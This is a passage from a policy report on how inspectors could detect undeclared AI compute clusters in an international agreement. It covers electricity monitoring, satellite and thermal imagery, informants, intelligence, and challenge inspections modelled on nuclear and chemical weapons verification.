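Parshall's estimates apply to a government that searches its own territory and trusts its meters. A foreign government would have to rely on records that the other state provides, steal records or take its own measurements of the grid. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data fairly readily, because such data are less sensitive than most intelligence. But a state that hid a data centre would have a strong reason to alter the data before sharing them.

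National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal an undeclared cluster. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth to check whether the growth figures were exaggerated, but a single cluster's electricity use is far smaller than the errors in such comparisons. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 H100s would use 1.4 terawatt-hours a year. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and grids lose a few percent of their electricity in transmission.

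A foreign government can independently observe mostly the large equipment. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines that supply smelters and desalination plants. A state could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues argue that this would take a long time and that satellites would detect the digging. The lines show how much power a site could receive but not how the site uses it, since a smelter converted into a data centre could keep the same lines.

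Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification of clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, but do not count on it for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. They rate it as only somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory, even for the large clusters, presumably because the government has better tools, such as mandatory reports. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about deliberately concealed clusters, and expect power monitoring to work only partly even at 100,000 H100-equivalents.

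The limit of 10,000 seems reasonable for a foreign government working from outside, if the cluster is not behind a larger user's meter. It seems too pessimistic for a government with smart meters and the legal power to use them, since BC Hydro found loads hundreds of times smaller. An agreement could give foreign inspectors part of that advantage by letting them install their own fast meters on the supply lines of the largest industrial users. They could look for the rhythm of training behind a smelter's steady demand, although someone would first have to test whether it is visible.

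## Looking for undeclared sites in satellite and thermal images

Inspectors who cannot read a state's electricity meters can still use commercial satellite images, which show much of the equipment that powers and cools AI chips, though not the chips themselves. Researchers already use these images to estimate the capacity of large data centres whose locations they know. Finding a site that nobody has disclosed is much harder, and there is far less evidence that analysts can do it.

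### What an analyst looks for

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by a professional imagery analyst, describes these features in more detail.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
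|---|---|---|
| Data hall | A very large building with a flat, often white roof | A warehouse looks similar, but has loading areas and lorries along its edges |
| Cooling tower | A rectangular block with a few large round fans | Many other industries use cooling towers |
| Air-cooled chiller | A box with many small fans, usually in a row with others | The fans are clear only in very sharp images |
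| Backup generator | A narrow box without fans, in a row beside the hall | It resembles a shipping container |
| Gas turbine | A larger unit with a round exhaust stack | The power plant may be far from the data centre |
| Substation | A grey slab with transformers and cables | In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building |

How much detail an analyst can see depends on how much ground each pixel covers. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which show cleared land and new buildings. An analyst needs pixels of about 50 centimetres to identify the equipment, and 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a chiller. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing all of China's roughly 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost $144 million at the lowest price and almost $3 billion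 at $300 per square kilometre. It would be cheaper to use free images to find places where the land has changed, then buy sharp images of only those places.

Construction is the easiest stage to observe. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof, and install the cooling and electrical equipment near the end. Before the roof goes on, a photograph may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Old images are easier to get than new ones, so inspectors who became suspicious of a finished building could check images of its construction.

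### From cooling equipment to chips

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment gives a rough indication of their power. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity relates to things visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. If a site has *n* cooling units and each can remove an amount of heat *q*, its IT power is about

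$$P_{IT} = \frac{n\,q}{k},$$

where *k* is an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. The four remaining buildings have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

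According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres, about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. At that rate, the four buildings would have about 216 megawatts of capacity in use. Excluding one building that did not yet seem to be running leaves 170 megawatts.

Small details suggested that the other three were running. One photograph showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had coloured "ghosts", because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades had moved in between. In March 2026, one building had a crane over it and no vapour, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

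Photographs could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips take four months to get from sale to use. They estimated that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the capacity of an H100, so these chips alone amount to

$$105{,}000 \times 0.76 \approx 80{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}.$$

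The estimated total was 81,000 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. An inspecting side that used this estimate to check a declaration therefore could not object if the state declared half as many chips, or one and a half times as many. It would also have to decide whether to trust the 76% occupancy figure, because the estimate would rise to about 107,000 if every rack were full.

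### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that means between about 120 and 240 megawatts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This is not an independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data.

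One of the model's best results was for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, where it estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers with two fans each. This almost exactly matched a permit. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building there only 79 megawatts of IT power and does not explain how the two numbers are related. Google may have installed much more cooling than its computers need. If so, the Omaha result shows that the model can measure cooling equipment accurately, which is only part of estimating how many chips a building holds.

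Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's model at first gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. The figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, so the analysts noticed that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt also varies a great deal. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. By Epoch AI's figures, SpaceX's Colossus 2 uses 0.84, because its Nvidia chips are newer and more efficient. The same 100 megawatts of cooling could therefore serve 48,000 H100-equivalents at one site and 118,000 at the other. For now, Chinese clusters are easier to find than American ones of equal capacity because they use more power, but this difference will shrink as Huawei's chips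 improve or if a state fills a secret site with smuggled Nvidia chips.

### How much of the world analysts have mapped

Open-source mapping has grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) described a dataset, based largely on public reports, that covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. That November, Epoch AI opened a database that relied more on satellite images and permits. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) counted 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

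In early December 2026, Epoch AI's dataset covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A small research group found this much in about a year, so an intelligence agency with better satellites should be able to find more. The remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024.

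Coverage of China is much thinner. Cottier and Bye searched its main data-centre regions, examined several of the largest candidates in detail, and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes one of them, also in Inner Mongolia, with 221 megawatts of IT power and about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Together with Horinger, that makes 204,000, or about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Those companies own more now, so the share is smaller.

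A commercial map is more complete but covers data centres of every kind. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 1,000 Chinese facilities totalling over 24 gigawatts. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the full data, so outsiders cannot easily check the count. They also say that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The facilities on their map average about 24 megawatts, so at most about a quarter of them can be larger than 100 megawatts.

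Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could provide a significant amount of computing power. A site just below that size could hold more than 50,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. A map of only the largest sites would therefore be of little help in enforcing a ban like the one in MIRI's draft.

### Checking announcements against photographs

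Satellite images are already useful for checking an owner's claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' study compared photographs of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by Khazna, the company building it. In October 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth. The following April, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August.

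The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". But Khazna's first schedule had the site operating by September 2025, and it later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Inspectors could compare a state's declaration with images in the same way. If a state said that a data centre was still under construction and held no chips, photographs of a finished building with cars outside and fans turning would be a reason to visit.

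The study also examined xAI's first Colossus site in Tennessee. One substation there had a published capacity of 150 megawatts. Another was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This agreed with plans the local utility had already announced, so it was a check on the method and not a prediction. The estimate from the cooling equipment was less precise, at about 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with an expected capacity of 300 megawatts.

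Photographs also showed whether xAI was complying with its permits. After flights over the site revealed the unpermitted gas turbines, xAI removed some, and in July 2025 it received permission to keep 15. A satellite image from October showed 12. Checking a count against a permitted limit is close to what arms inspectors do, and it worked here because turbines are large and stood outdoors, where an analyst could count them. A limit on chips would be much harder to check this way. The study cites two sceptics, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from satellite images.

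### What a thermal image adds

An ordinary photograph shows that a building has chillers, but usually not whether they are running. Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, which warm surfaces give off more strongly than cool ones. The British company SatVu launched the thermal satellite HotSat-2 in March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that it entered commercial service in June.

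HotSat-2's images have pixels of up to 3.5 metres, so the fans in Omaha, at 5.5 metres across, would span less than two pixels. An analyst could see which groups of cooling units were warm, and probably which large transformers were, but not how each small fan was working. That should often be enough to tell which of several buildings is in use.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises that thermal images will show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and whether its heat is consistent with the owner's claims about capacity. SatVu published this two months before HotSat-2's launch, as marketing for investors, and gave no error rates. Its one example is a bitcoin mine in Texas. The image may well show which equipment there was running, but a bitcoin mine's heat looks much like an AI cluster's.

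Heat is also a poor measure of how much computing a site does. A surface at absolute temperature *T* that is Δ*T* warmer than its surroundings gives off extra radiation of about

$$\Delta M \approx 4\sigma T^3\,\Delta T,$$

where σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, this comes to about 6 watts per square metre for each degree. Suppose a building produces 60 megawatts of heat, and its cooling equipment covers 5,000 square metres and is 10 degrees warmer than the ground around it. The extra radiation is then 0.3 megawatts, or 0.5% of the heat. The rest leaves mostly as warm air and water vapour. If the fans ran faster, the surfaces might even get cooler while the building produced just as much heat.

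Weather and season affect the signal too. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light, although SatVu advertises monitoring that works "regardless of weather". Sunshine heats roofs and car parks, so a clear night gives better contrast than a summer afternoon. Wind cools warm surfaces. In winter, cooling equipment stands out more against the cold ground, but it also runs less.

The type of cooling may matter even more. An air-cooled chiller blows air over hot metal, which should be fairly easy to see in a thermal image. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water, so its surfaces stay closer to air temperature. In cold weather the vapour can form a visible cloud, but on a hot, dry day there may be none even at full power. A site that sends its heat into a river or a district heating system may have little warm equipment outside. A single thermal image in which a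 site looks cool is therefore weak evidence that it is idle, and inspectors would want several, taken in different conditions.

The evidence from other organisations comes mostly from drones. SynMax, an American data company, analysed thermal drone images of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. It used warm heat exchangers to distinguish buildings that were running AI workloads from those that only had power. Epoch AI also uses thermal drone images to help work out when sites start operating. This supports the idea that heat can reveal whether a data centre is running, but a drone flies much closer than a satellite and needs access to the airspace, which a state hiding a data centre would refuse. SynMax also has a commercial interest, because it sells its analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' study leaves thermal satellite images to future research, and no independent test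 of HotSat-2 on AI data centres seems to be public.

Searching a whole country with thermal images would be slow. SatVu says one scene covers 16 square kilometres, so imaging all of China once would take 600,000 scenes, or 20 months even at 1,000 scenes a day. Thermal images are more useful for checking a building that inspectors already suspect.

### Known sites and hidden ones

Most of the sites Epoch AI has located were not hidden, although 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes its work as a hunt. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, then uses satellite images to find the exact spot and measure it. The New York Times, for example, alerted it to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Knowing that some were in Madison County, analysts searched images of the county, found a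 large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. At Horinger, construction began after an official ceremony.

Analysts have found some sites with less help. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in Ohio, Epoch AI came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. This shows that analysts can recognise a data centre they were not looking for, although they were searching a small area and neither company had tried to disguise its buildings. These successes are good evidence that analysts can measure known sites to within a factor of about 1.4, but much weaker evidence that they could find a site whose owner had kept it out of the news and the permit records.

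The Federation of American Scientists' study similarly calls satellite photographs "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", partly because the buildings may be too generic to recognise. It describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, since software would need very many training images and would have to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

A blind test could show how serious these problems are. The organisers would choose a region where they knew every data centre, give analysts or software only the images, and count the data centres missed and the other buildings wrongly reported. No such test seems to have been published for AI data centres, so nobody can give an error rate for finding them.

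Even good software could produce many false alarms. Suppose a country has a million large buildings and 50 of them contain undeclared clusters. Software that found 90% of the clusters and wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings would produce 45 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. Analysts could check all of these in about 2,500 hours, at 15 minutes per building. The five missed clusters are a bigger worry, because nobody would look at them again. Software trained on images of ordinary data centres would probably do worse on disguised ones, so a useful test would have to include disguised sites.

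### Existing buildings and underground sites

A state can avoid most of the visible construction by putting a cluster in an existing building. OpenAI's planned data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, is at a Foxconn factory that already has a substation, according to Epoch AI. Nobody is hiding that project, but it shows how little may need to change on the outside. A search for cleared land or new grid connections would miss a converted factory.

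The cooling equipment would usually still change, because factories rarely need to remove as much heat from one hall as AI chips produce. Inspectors could compare old and new photographs of the same roof and look for added chillers or cooling towers. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the massive chillers of a large data centre are hard to hide. This is probably true of most designs, but not of Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside and can each hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

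Data centres often have enough backup generators to supply their peak power, but some have far fewer, increasingly including the largest AI sites. A small number of generators therefore does not rule out a large cluster. Thermal images would be less useful at a steelworks or smelter, where much of the site is already hot. Inspectors might instead notice a mismatch, such as a factory with new cooling equipment but fewer lorries collecting its products.

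An underground site would hide the data hall, but building it would be conspicuous. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100s fills about 3,100 racks that take up 3 square metres each, and the power and cooling equipment takes up twice as much floor space as the racks. With ceilings 6 metres high, workers would have to dig out about 170,000 cubic metres of rock. Rock takes up roughly 50% more space once broken, so removing it would take about 17,000 lorry loads of 15 cubic metres each. Satellites could photograph the traffic, the tunnel entrances and the heap of rock. Using an old mine or an existing bunker would avoid much of the digging, although inspectors could list and watch these sites.

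The site would still have to release its heat, because rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb 170 to 200 megawatts for long. It would need large air shafts, cooling towers or a supply of water. If water carried the heat away and warmed by 5 degrees, the site would need eight to ten cubic metres of it every second. A thermal satellite might detect the warm water where it entered a river or lake, before it mixed with the rest.

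For a cluster of 1,000 H100s, all of this would be about a hundredth of the size. The digging would fill some 170 lorries, and the cooling water would be about 100 litres a second. From orbit, the work would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary building project.

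## Using informants, intelligence and inspections of suspected sites

A cluster too small to recognise from orbit still needs people to buy it, install it and keep it running, and any of them might reveal it. It also leaves a record of invoices and bank transfers, and foreign intelligence agencies may overhear the people in charge. Inspectors can use such evidence to decide which building to visit, though it seldom proves that the building holds undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six included challenge inspections, five included whistleblower protections, and four included human intelligence or interviews.

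### People who might talk

Many kinds of people would know about a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues list AI researchers, the officials who ordered the project, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Judging by published credits, a leading model can involve hundreds of researchers or more. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini.

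Suppose each of *n* people has a chance *q* of telling an outsider in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within *t* years is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{nt}.$$

If *q*, each person's chance of leaking in a given year, is 0.1%, a project with 500 people has a 78% chance of a leak within three years, while one with 50 people has a 14% chance. These chances could be much lower in a closed state, because the government would choose people who seemed loyal, watch them closely and threaten their families, which would discourage everyone on the project from leaking.

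Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification of clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. They expect governments to sign an agreement like MIRI's only if concern about AI is widespread, in which case some people in a secret project would probably share it. This is plausible for a large project, but a cluster that small could be just two servers, which three or four people could install and run. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of such programmes unclear. They also expect AI to do more of the research, which would leave fewer potential informants, although a site would still need builders, technicians and managers.

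An informant also needs a safe way to make contact. Encryption does not help someone whose office has a hidden camera and whose computer has a back door. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest regular meetings in a building that the inspecting side controls. The inspected state would have to send relevant employees, and every meeting would last the same amount of time so that nobody could identify an informant by a longer one.

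That could work well for the staff of declared companies, but a state would not send anyone from a secret site. Inspectors would have to hear about the site from a supplier, or from a former colleague who noticed that a whole team had left. MIRI's draft would let inspectors follow the employment of researchers who used to work on restricted topics. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to notice if many disappeared. In a similar case in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

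Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An arms agreement would produce no penalties to share, so governments would have to fund the rewards. MIRI's draft leaves payments out because they might look like bribing citizens to betray their country. Instead, it offers asylum to informants and their families, cancels any contract that forbids them to report, and treats retaliation as a violation.

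The draft also contains a rule that could endanger informants. It requires the agreement's technical body to protect their identities, but also to pass everything it learns about compliance, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A report about a secret Chinese site would therefore reach the Chinese government, which might identify the informant from details that only a dozen people knew. The draft needs an exception for reports about the government that would receive them.

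In a closed state, insiders may not talk until the government falls. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026), which carries out inspections under the convention, reports that in August 2025 experts from Assad's chemical weapons programme disclosed a location with undeclared items. Its inspectors could not visit safely until 2026. Such a delay would be far too long for AI, since a few months may be enough to train a model.

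### Interviews, invoices and interception

Inspectors can question people who have not come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a site, and Scher proposes interviews with AI researchers and officials. Interviewers could ask ten technicians separately where a delivery of servers went, then compare the answers. Even people who intended to lie might contradict one another on details they had not rehearsed.

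The main weakness of relying on informants is that they may be afraid to speak. MIRI's draft lets a researcher's own government oversee an interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a state secret with an official listening. Before the 2003 war, Iraqi scientists often refused to talk to UN inspectors without a witness or a tape recorder. Better lie detectors might help, and Scher suggests funding research on them. Scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing the technology because governments could abuse it. Their advice seems better, because the governments most likely to hide a cluster might also use lie detectors on potential informants.

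Financial records could reveal purchases of chips, cooling equipment and electricity that do not fit a company's declared business. An auditor would probably notice $3 billion spent on 100,000 H100s, but a large company could more easily hide the $31 million needed to buy 1,000. A government can also forge documents or pay from a secret budget. For example, the United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb during the Second World War without telling most of Congress.

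If a state buys from abroad, its suppliers' records are harder for it to control than records kept at home. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. Two months later, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme.

Intelligence agencies can collect evidence about another state without its permission. Scher and Thiergart suggest directing cyber operations and interception at AI developers, data centres and chipmakers. However, a careful government could keep a secret project off outside networks and look for spies among its staff. Most countries also lack the intelligence services to investigate a great power. Baker and colleagues argue that these countries could rely on the United States to check China and on China to check the United States, but this would not protect them if both powers were cheating and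 neither wanted to expose the other.

### How hidden nuclear sites came to light

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. Four well-known cases came to light in quite different ways:

| Hidden activity | Who found it, and how | How long it had gone unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Inspectors, after Iraq's defeat in 1991 and with a defector's help | About ten years |
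| North Korea's extra plutonium | IAEA inspectors, from samples at a declared site in 1992 | Up to about three years |
| The Natanz enrichment plant in Iran | An Iranian exile group, which announced it in August 2002 | About two years after construction began |
| The Fordow enrichment plant in Iran | Western intelligence agencies, whose governments announced it in September 2009 | About three years for the public, but less for the agencies |

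The failure in Iraq was the most serious. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that Iraq ran its secret programme in buildings next to facilities the IAEA was inspecting. The inspectors were there to check declared nuclear material, and their agreement with Iraq gave them little power to look elsewhere. The negotiators of such agreements had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret sites, and that states would not accept more intrusive inspections.

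North Korea's declaration failed a test similar to a chip balance. It said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples showed it had done so several times. American satellite images then pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused, and the matter went to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration within months, but other states failed to stop the programme.

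The public learned of Iran's nuclear site at Natanz from exiles rather than inspectors, even though it was a large construction site in open country. Iran argued that it had not yet broken any rule, because its agreement required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. MIRI's draft has a similar gap, since its register lists clusters of chips but not data centres where chips have yet to be installed. A duty to declare large data centres when construction begins would give inspectors a reason to act before the chips arrived.

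Iran's Fordow enrichment plant lies inside a mountain. Iran told the IAEA about it only days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly, probably because Iran had learned that they knew. The case is encouraging because intelligence agencies found an underground site before it was operating. However, the agencies had strong reasons to look for such a plant and were already watching Iran closely.

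These cases cannot show what share of secret sites inspectors and spies find, because nobody can count the ones that remain secret. Baker thinks few successful nuclear weapons programmes have stayed hidden, partly because a bomb deters enemies only if they know about it. This argument is weaker for AI, because a state could use a secretly trained model for research or cyberattacks without revealing that it existed.

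### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as demanding design information earlier and taking environmental samples. It also developed the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that dozens of states have accepted since the late 1990s. Besides their nuclear material, these states must declare other buildings at nuclear sites, uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges.

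Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. A state that cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in another way, for instance at a neighbouring location. This leaves some room for evasion, but the IAEA can make a request without a vote by other governments.

Baker found no known case of a state building or running a secret plant to make nuclear fuel while under the protocol. In Iran, inspectors used the protocol's powers to sample three undeclared locations, and at all three they found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The record is good but short, and a state planning to cheat can decline to sign. Inspections also often leave questions open. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement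 and the protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

An AI agreement could copy the wider declarations by covering data centres without AI chips, buildings next to declared sites, and factories that make servers. It could not copy environmental sampling, because uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, while a chip leaves no such trace once it is removed. Inspectors might find only empty racks and an unusually large cooling system, so they would have to arrive sooner than nuclear inspectors.

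### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW, whose Executive Council can block the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so. Neither state involved may vote.

If the inspection goes ahead, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival, and let them in within 108 hours. Meanwhile, the team can monitor vehicles leaving. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it may cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets.

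No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Scher reported in June 2026 that the right was still unused, and no later request is known. States have made no request even when they suspected violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses the procedure after a gas attack in the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018, and calls a request "uncharted territory".

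The OPCW explains that states have preferred other kinds of mission to challenge inspections. Its staff have investigated chemical weapons in Syria and carried out special missions in countries including Britain, Germany and Ukraine. Many such missions take place at the invitation of the country where the incident happened, so inspectors don't have to enter against its will. A state that requests a challenge inspection is publicly accusing another. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. The first request would also be more dramatic the longer states go without making one.

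The system is also harder to keep ready when it isn't used. In May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 20 had not given the OPCW usable information about visas. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring each side to carry out a few challenge inspections every year, whether or not it suspects a violation. Governments would then settle the practical details early, and requesting an inspection would no longer amount to an accusation.

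### A veto for the inspected power

MIRI's draft requires faster access to suspected sites than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Once its Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each state, although the council can change the limit.

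But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory. The rule is much weaker than those in earlier agreements:

| Agreement | Decision needed for an inspection | Can the inspected state block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | A request by the IAEA | Not formally, but it can offer access elsewhere |
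| Chemical Weapons Convention | None, unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | Approval by at least 30 of 51 council members | No |
| MIRI's draft | Consensus of the council | Yes, if it is a council member |

The veto would also give a suspected country advance warning. As a council member, it would hear the accusation before the vote, but searches of departing vehicles would begin only after the vote. A site with 1,000 H100s has 125 eight-chip servers, which together weigh about 16 tonnes. If ten teams each needed 15 minutes per server, they could empty the racks in about three hours. The same teams would need 13 days to remove 100,000 H100s, so the delay matters much less at the largest sites.

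A veto would still be some evidence of cheating. Suppose the inspecting side thinks there is a 20% chance that a building holds a secret cluster, and that a state would block the inspection 90% of the time if it were guilty and 30% of the time if it only wanted to protect military secrets. After a veto, the chance of a secret cluster rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%.$$

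If innocent states blocked only 5% of inspections, the probability that a state blocking one was guilty would rise to 82%. A veto would therefore be stronger evidence of guilt if innocent states had become used to accepting inspections.

Even after a veto, the draft lets a state act alone on "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence, starting with measures such as sanctions and using force only as a last resort. This makes the veto more dangerous, because the veto removes the easiest way to check the suspicion before the dispute escalates. The consensus rule largely defeats the purpose of challenge inspections for the two states most able to run a secret project. The procedure would work better against other states, unless one of the two powers wanted to protect an ally.

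If the accused could not vote, a council of two would be left with only the accuser. Each power would in effect have a right to inspect the other, and the annual limit would prevent endless demands. This seems reasonable, as American and Soviet inspectors had similar quotas for declared missile sites. Alternatively, Scher suggests using an international judge for searches, one whom the host country has agreed to in advance.

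Twenty inspections a year would be far too few for a random search, so inspectors would depend on good tips. If each tip independently had a 10% chance of being right, 20 visits would have an 88% chance of finding at least one hidden site. With a 1% chance per tip, that would fall to 18%.

### Satellites, spying and evidence nobody can show

In arms control treaties, "national technical means" are a state's own satellites and other sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on them entirely for verification in the SALT I agreements of 1972, because the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Later treaties, including New START, contain similar promises.

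MIRI's draft repeats SALT I's bans on interference and concealment. The ban on interference would prohibit a state from blinding a satellite that was photographing its data centres. The ban on concealment is useful because camouflage over a cooling plant would be a violation even if inspectors never proved that there were chips at the site. But operators have ordinary reasons to build roofs and fences and to bury cables. SALT I allowed existing construction practices to continue, and an AI agreement would need similar exceptions.

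The draft also counts cyber operations and signals intelligence as national technical means. Under a literal reading, a company that expelled foreign hackers from its network might be guilty of interfering with those means. The draft requires states to follow "generally recognized principles of international law", but governments disagree about what those principles allow in cyberspace. A safer text would explicitly protect satellites and agreed sensors, and leave out hacking.

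A government may also have good evidence that it cannot show. Publishing an intercepted call could reveal which phone it had tapped, and publishing a satellite photograph could reveal how much detail its satellites can capture. Allies often share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on. But other states have little reason to trust a rival's secret evidence. In 2003, for example, the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim relied largely on a defector who had fabricated his account.

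An intelligence agency can protect its sources by giving inspectors only an address and a reason to look there, so that the inspectors can collect evidence that everyone may see. The IAEA already depends heavily on tips from national agencies, and Baker suggests that the IAEA's own investigations may give the findings an international credibility that the agencies lack. In 1993, the United States went further and showed its satellite images of North Korea to the IAEA's governing board. This probably did little harm, since the satellites were no secret, but an agency would be much less willing to expose a human source.

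MIRI's draft requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection, so an address alone would not be enough. The accuser might have to choose between exposing a source and giving up the inspection. Allowing a fixed number of inspections each year without justification would avoid this.

### After an unclear result or a refusal

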